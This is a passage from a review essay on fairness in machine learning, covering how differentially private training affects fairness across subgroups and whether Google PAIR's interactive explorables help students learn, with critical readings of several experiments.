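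With δ = 0, a private learner that can produce a classifier from one dataset must also be able to produce it from any neighbouring dataset, because a positive probability can't be at most e^ε times zero. Any two datasets are linked by a chain of neighbours, so the learner must be able to produce the same classifiers from every dataset. If it also guarantees fairness, it can produce only classifiers that would be fair on every possible population.

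If a classifier approves some person in group A and rejects some person in group B, one can always imagine a population of people who look just like these two, in which nearly everyone in B deserves approval and nearly everyone in A deserves rejection. The classifier would be grossly unfair in that population. Only classifiers that give everyone the same answer avoid this problem.

So the theorem rules out a useful learner that has δ = 0, must work on any population, and never produces an unfair classifier. The last condition is very strong, because any nonzero probability of an unfair classifier violates it. If two datasets differ in 1,000 people and ε = 1, the probability of a given classifier can shrink by a factor of e^1000 between them and still be above zero. The theorem doesn't cover DP-SGD, which normally has a δ above zero.

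Cummings and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that is private, keeps its accuracy, and is approximately fair with high probability. This doesn't contradict Agarwal, because "with high probability" allows an occasional unfair result. In *How unfair is private learning?* (2022), Sanyal, Hu and Yang prove a limit that is closer to the example of the slanted 1s. When the data contain many rare subgroups, a private learner can't be highly accurate both overall and on the minority groups. Giving up some overall accuracy can restore fairness, even under strict privacy.

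### Can better training remove the gap?

Berrada and colleagues argue that the large disparities in earlier work came from poor private models rather than from privacy itself. They first trained an image model on 14 million public images, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to chest X-rays. On one collection of 224,000 X-rays, AUC was 90.0% without privacy, 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1. On a second collection of 377,000 X-rays, they compared patients by age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs. The gaps between groups were not systematically larger in the private models.

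Public pre-training can't fully explain this success, because Suriyakumar and colleagues had also started from a model pre-trained on public images. Their X-ray model scored 0.51 even in their "low privacy" setting, where ε was about 174,000 and the guarantee gave almost no protection. Strict privacy can't have caused that failure, so much of it must have come from how they trained the model. Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches and a network design better suited to DP-SGD, and they averaged the model's parameters over training.

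Their privacy guarantee doesn't cover the public images, and they warn that a group may need some minimum size to do as well as it would without privacy. Shen (2023), in a summary with the same title, explains that the study compared private and ordinary models of the same accuracy. If privacy lowers accuracy and less accurate models have larger gaps, such a comparison misses part of the harm. This matters little for the X-rays, because accuracy fell only slightly at ε = 8.

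Santana de Oliveira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from five datasets on income, employment, law exams and reoffending. Earlier researchers had usually used DP-SGD with the settings that worked best for an ordinary model. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues instead searched for the network and settings that worked best with DP-SGD. For predicting employment, the gap in AUC between the best and worst subgroups was 0.34 without DP-SGD, 0.31 with DP-SGD and the old settings, and 0.21 with DP-SGD and the new ones. Compared with the ordinary models, the tuned private models had smaller gaps in the share of positive predictions on all five datasets, but smaller gaps in AUC on only three. The search also weakened the privacy guarantee, raising the total ε from 5 to 27.

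In a retest, *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. They couldn't confirm that tuning reliably removes the disparity, though it could give a better balance than reusing the old settings. They also found that private training can widen the gap on one measure but not on another, so the teams may disagree partly because they chose different measures.

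Training aimed directly at fairness may not be enough either. In *Exploring the Unfairness of DP-SGD Across Settings*, Noe, Herskind and Søgaard (2022) trained models to detect toxic comments about eight groups, with a method that minimises error for the worst-off group. Differences between the groups still grew as privacy became stricter.

PATE, which Google PAIR recommends where public data exist, might do better for small groups. It trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, then uses their noisy votes to label public examples for a "student" model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites evidence that PATE has a smaller disparate impact than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against PATE because they thought it unrealistic to expect suitable public data in health care.

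Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, warn that sabotage is another danger. They designed an attack that makes a model unfair while it trains on private data, and found that training methods that resist attacks often produce unfair models too, even when combined with techniques meant to improve fairness. This dilemma concerns security more than clipping and noise, so better tuning of DP-SGD wouldn't resolve it.

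### Results from 2026

Recent work suggests that privacy sometimes harms small groups and that good training sometimes, but not always, prevents the harm. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, trace the disparity to three causes: clipping, unequal amounts of data, and features that are faint compared with the noise. The last of these could explain why small groups sometimes do well and large ones badly. They also show that public pre-training helps less as the private data become less similar to the public data. When they rotated the private images by 45°, the accuracy of one pre-trained model fell from 91% to 43%. However, Berrada and colleagues' pre-training still worked on chest X-rays, which look very different from everyday photos, so it is hard to predict how different the private data can be before pre-training stops helping.

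In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained differentially private generators of face images, used the images to train classifiers, and tested the classifiers on real photos. On one dataset, rarer groups lost more AUC at ε = 10, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. At ε = 1 the correlation vanished, but the average AUC had fallen to 0.51, barely above chance. On the other dataset, neither privacy level showed a clear relationship. Some common groups also did badly. People in their twenties and Latino or Hispanic people each made up more than 15% of the first dataset and lost over 20% of their AUC.

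For language models, the evidence comes from a single system. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma-1B, which they believe is the only publicly available language model pre-trained with DP-SGD (ε = 2). It showed less preference for stereotyped sentences than two ordinary models did, but it was not consistently less biased when completing text, answering questions or classifying people. Neither ordinary model was an exact counterpart, because one came from a newer model family and the other was twice the size.

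Two gaps in the research make it hard to advise developers. The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found that most medical studies report fairness at only one privacy level, although the face experiments suggest that the pattern can change completely between two levels. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), it is also an open question how common techniques for making models fairer affect each subgroup's privacy and how they interact with differential privacy.

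## Use in teaching, and whether interaction helps people learn

The best-documented classroom use of an explorable is *Child Maltreatment Hotline*, an exercise that the makers of a course for law and data science students adapted from *Measuring Fairness*. The explorable's open licence (Apache 2.0) lets anyone change and republish it.

Students advise a committee on a hotline that has become busier during the Covid-19 pandemic. Interns take the calls, and a model determines which are dismissed and which go to a certified social worker for investigation. In the data, 30% of the children are at risk. An aggressive model misses few at-risk children, but it wastes social workers' time and burdens families with needless investigations. Students use a slider like Pearce's to set how aggressive the model is, and they also choose which data sources it may use.

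Suppose that 300 of 1,000 calls concern children at risk, and that one slider setting flags 240 of those calls and 140 of the other 700. A more aggressive setting flags 285 of the at-risk calls and 315 of the others. It finds 45 more children at risk but causes 175 more needless investigations, or about four for each extra child. Better data could reduce both kinds of error, but the model might then have to search government records about the families, which would reduce their privacy.

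The exercise counts children as at risk if the child protection agency would remove them from home within two years of the call. This measures what the agency does, which may differ from the danger the child is in. If the agency removes children from poor families more readily, the model will learn that pattern, just as the model in *Hidden Bias* learned from women's unfairly low grades. The exercise's text doesn't mention this problem. It also doesn't compare groups of children, so students learn about the trade-off between two kinds of error but not about the impossibility result.

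Even the simpler trade-off can confuse people who work with these models. The course's teachers give the example of an imaginary lawyer at a social media company. The company's engineers tell the lawyer that their algorithm removes 90% of inciting posts and that only 20% of the posts it removes are harmless. The lawyer finds clearly harmless posts among those removed and asks for fewer mistakes. The engineers set a stricter threshold, which cuts the harmless share to 5%, but the algorithm now catches only 70% of inciting posts and the lawyer is unhappy again.

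The course first ran in May 2020, with about 20 students from each discipline. It aimed to get lawyers and data scientists talking to each other, teach them about responsible AI, and give them a sense of professional responsibility. The early classes were difficult, and one data science student considered dropping out, feeling unable to argue like the lawyers. The teachers therefore planned a gentler opening class for March 2022, in which mixed teams would balance human values against technical constraints. The course makers' website, *Teaching Responsible AI Together*, describes its sample activity, the hotline, in much the same way, so the hotline was probably the exercise for that class. It may still be in use, since the 2026 syllabus of Tel Aviv University and the Technion's *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society* opens with a class on social welfare, although it doesn't name the exercise.

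Of 44 students, 35 replied to a survey, and 33 of them said they would recommend the course. They had taken the 2020 edition, before the new opening class was introduced, so their answers are not evidence about the hotline exercise. It is unclear how many other courses assign the explorables, and a teacher's decision to assign one doesn't show that students learn from it.

### A direct test of four explorables

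Designers of interactive essays generally expect them to teach better than ordinary text. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites studies from science and engineering education in which learners gained more from models they could manipulate than from static material.

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, tested whether interaction helps people learn, using four of PAIR's own pieces: *Measuring Fairness*, *Measuring Diversity*, *Datasets Have Worldviews* and *What Have Language Models Learned?* One of the four researchers works at Google. They recruited US adults online, 605 of whom were usable participants, and randomly assigned each person to a topic and one of three conditions. Some people used the explorable, some read a PDF version without the interactive parts, and some got no tutorial. Before and after, everyone answered multiple-choice questions based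 on real incidents involving AI. Some questions asked what the problem was, and others asked how to fix it.

The table gives the average scores afterwards, out of 1, with about 50 people behind each number.

| | Explorable | PDF | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Fairness* | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| *Measuring Diversity* | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| *Datasets Have Worldviews* | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
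| *What Have Language Models Learned?* | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy", mainly because scores rose significantly in the explorable groups on three of the four topics. But scores also rose among people who had no tutorial. On the fairness questions, that group improved the most, from an average of 0.39 to 0.75, compared with 0.47 to 0.77 for the explorable group and 0.41 to 0.70 for the PDF group.

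The likely reason is that the two tests used different questions. The first fairness test was about microphones that detect gunshots in high-crime neighbourhoods. The second was about an algorithm that rates delivery drivers, and it may have been easier. A harder second test could also explain why some scores on language models fell in all three conditions.

Across all four topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, people who read the explorables scored 0.01 higher than those who read the PDF and 0.04 higher than those who had no tutorial. Neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error was about 0.06 either way, so the explorables may still have a modest benefit over no tutorial, but a large one is unlikely on this test.

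The test was also a poor match for *Measuring Fairness*. None of the fairness questions were about recall, precision or base rates. They covered, for example, whether bad weather could unfairly lower a driver's rating, and whether drivers should be able to appeal. People can answer those correctly without having used the sliders, and understanding the impossibility result wouldn't help. The closest link to the explorable is a wrong answer, that making the model "more aggressive" would make its assessments more accurate. So the study can't show whether readers of *Measuring Fairness* learn its main point.

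The best evidence in the explorables' favour comes from questions about the topics people hadn't studied. Among people with similar scores on their own topic, those without a tutorial did significantly worse on the other topics than explorable readers. PDF readers didn't do significantly worse than explorable readers, which suggests that any benefit may come from reading about AI rather than from interacting with diagrams. Zhao and colleagues also paid people $4 if they had a tutorial and $2 if they didn't, to reflect the time required, and this may have affected how carefully people answered.

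Zhao and colleagues' second argument about transfer is weaker. For three of the explorables, readers did about as well on other topics as on their own, which the researchers take as a sign that the knowledge generalised. But the same result would be expected if readers had learned nothing specific to their own topic. People in the diversity groups did better on diversity questions than on the rest in all three conditions, including the one with no tutorial, so those questions were probably easier.

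### Most people leave the controls alone

Zhao and colleagues required people in the explorable condition to interact with the piece for at least five minutes. Without such a rule, many readers don't touch the controls.

*Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, by Yan, Zhou and colleagues, reports an experiment at the University of Utah that used the researchers' own teaching material, not PAIR's. The lesson covered disparate impact, a fairness measure that shares its name with a legal theory. The measure is the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision, divided by the rate for the advantaged group. If a bank approves 30% of women and 40% of men, the result is 0.75, while equal approval rates would give 1.

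The participants were 413 students from the business school's research pool. Yan and colleagues excluded 31 who were studying computer science, leaving 382. They had randomly assigned the students to one of three versions of the lesson:

- **Text and images** (134 students) explained the calculation using pictures of confusion matrices, which are tables that count a model's correct and incorrect predictions.
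- **A static diagram** (126 students) added a chart of the fairness measure.
- **An interactive diagram** (122 students) let students change the numbers in the tables and watch the measure move.

Students answered the same short set of questions before and after the lesson. Yan and colleagues call this the recall test, using "recall" to mean memory rather than Pearce's measure. Students could look back at the lesson while answering, so it didn't test memory alone. The average score before the lesson was only 17%. Scores rose about 13 percentage points more with either kind of diagram than with text and images. The difference between the two kinds of diagram was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to +13 points.

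A second set of questions tested deeper comprehension. The three groups didn't differ significantly on these, and all did badly. Yan and colleagues suspect that the lesson contained too much text, which some students had complained about.

The experiment supports using diagrams, at least for learning the basics, but it provides very little evidence about interaction because only 16 of the 122 students in the interactive group interacted with the diagram. The other 106 were effectively looking at a static one. Even if changing the numbers raised a student's gain by 30 points, the group average would rise by only about 4 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. Seven of the 16 said the interactive design had helped them understand the measure. Nobody knows why the other 106 didn't use it. They may not have noticed it, or may have had little motivation in an online study done for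 course credit.

A class trial of Utah's full set of interactive materials went better, but only six students took the course and three answered the survey. The two instructors praised the materials, which they had helped design.

### Interaction and the disease test

*Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) had a similar problem. Its task closely resembles Pearce's clinic. Out of 100 people, 6 have a disease. The test comes back positive for 4 of those 6 and for 16 of the 94 healthy people. Participants had to say how many people test positive (20) and how many of those are sick (4). In the terms of *Measuring Fairness*, they were working out the test's precision, which is 20%.

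All participants saw the numbers in words alongside a picture of 100 small figures. For about half of them, the picture also had checkboxes for hiding or showing the sick, the healthy, and those with positive or negative results. Among the 472 people in the analysis, 53% of those with the checkboxes answered correctly, compared with 57% of those without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

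Only 43% of those who had checkboxes used them. Of these, 70% answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who left the boxes alone. This gap may partly or wholly reflect effort, since people who use the controls probably also try harder at the problem. The static group helps separate the effect of effort from that of the checkboxes. If unused checkboxes make no difference, 40% of the less engaged people in the static group should also have answered correctly. The static group scored 57% overall, so its more engaged members would have scored about 80%. There is therefore no sign that the checkboxes helped the people who used them, although the margin of error on the 80% is around 20 points.

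Zhao and colleagues found that readers of *Measuring Fairness* who did more of the activities related to identifying problems also improved more on the test, with a correlation of 0.36 after allowing for time spent. The same caution applies here, because curious readers may both click more and answer better.

Mosca and colleagues then tried five kinds of interaction on 1,980 new people: two versions of the checkboxes, dragging labels onto the picture, highlighting figures when the reader hovered over the text, and pop-up descriptions. None improved accuracy, and hovering reduced it for people with high spatial ability. This second comparison is less secure because its static group came from the first experiment, when the basic payment was $1.80 instead of $0.80.

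Of two earlier studies of such problems, one found that an interactive grid of figures worked better than a written description, and the other found that making a tree diagram interactive reduced accuracy. The two results are compatible if the benefit in the first study came from the picture rather than the interaction, which would also match what happened in Utah.

These checkboxes only hid or emphasised information that was already in the picture, whereas Pearce's slider shows what happens at other thresholds. A static page would need a series of pictures to do the same. Utah's interactive diagram also produced new results, but too few students used it for anyone to tell whether that matters.

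### Better results, and what students prefer

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which people read mathematical proofs and could call up worked examples of individual steps. They answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than people using a baseline system with a chatbot, and an instructor more often preferred their descriptions of the proofs. They called up an average of 10.8 examples, while the baseline group asked the chatbot an average of 2.8 questions. The result shows that readers will use interactive features that are quick and help with the task in front of them. But the experiment did not include a comparison with a well-made static page, and the researchers acknowledge that the novelty of the interface or its short examples may have helped.

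Plain text can also work for explaining the kind of trade-off that Pearce covers. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019), people without special help answered 36.7% of questions about an algorithm's trade-offs correctly. People did significantly better with either a text-based interface or one based on confusion matrices. Among all participants, 22.3% came to trust the algorithm more and 25.1% came to trust it less.

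In *A Case Study of Integrating Fairness Visualization Tools in Machine Learning Education*, Quedado, Zolyomi and Mashhadi (2022) asked 20 computer science students about six tools for checking models for bias. One was Google's What-If Tool, which lets users edit a data point and see how the model's prediction changes. The students generally favoured the interactive tools, but found that the What-If Tool's many options took time to learn. They also liked the simple charts in Aequitas, a less interactive tool from the University of Chicago.

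Quedado and colleagues write that the tools reinforced learning, but they collected opinions through focus groups and a survey and did not test what the students knew. Such opinions can be misleading. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, readers of the language model explorable rated their confidence in their knowledge of AI 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. This was the largest rise for any of the four explorables, but language models were also the only topic on which test scores fell.
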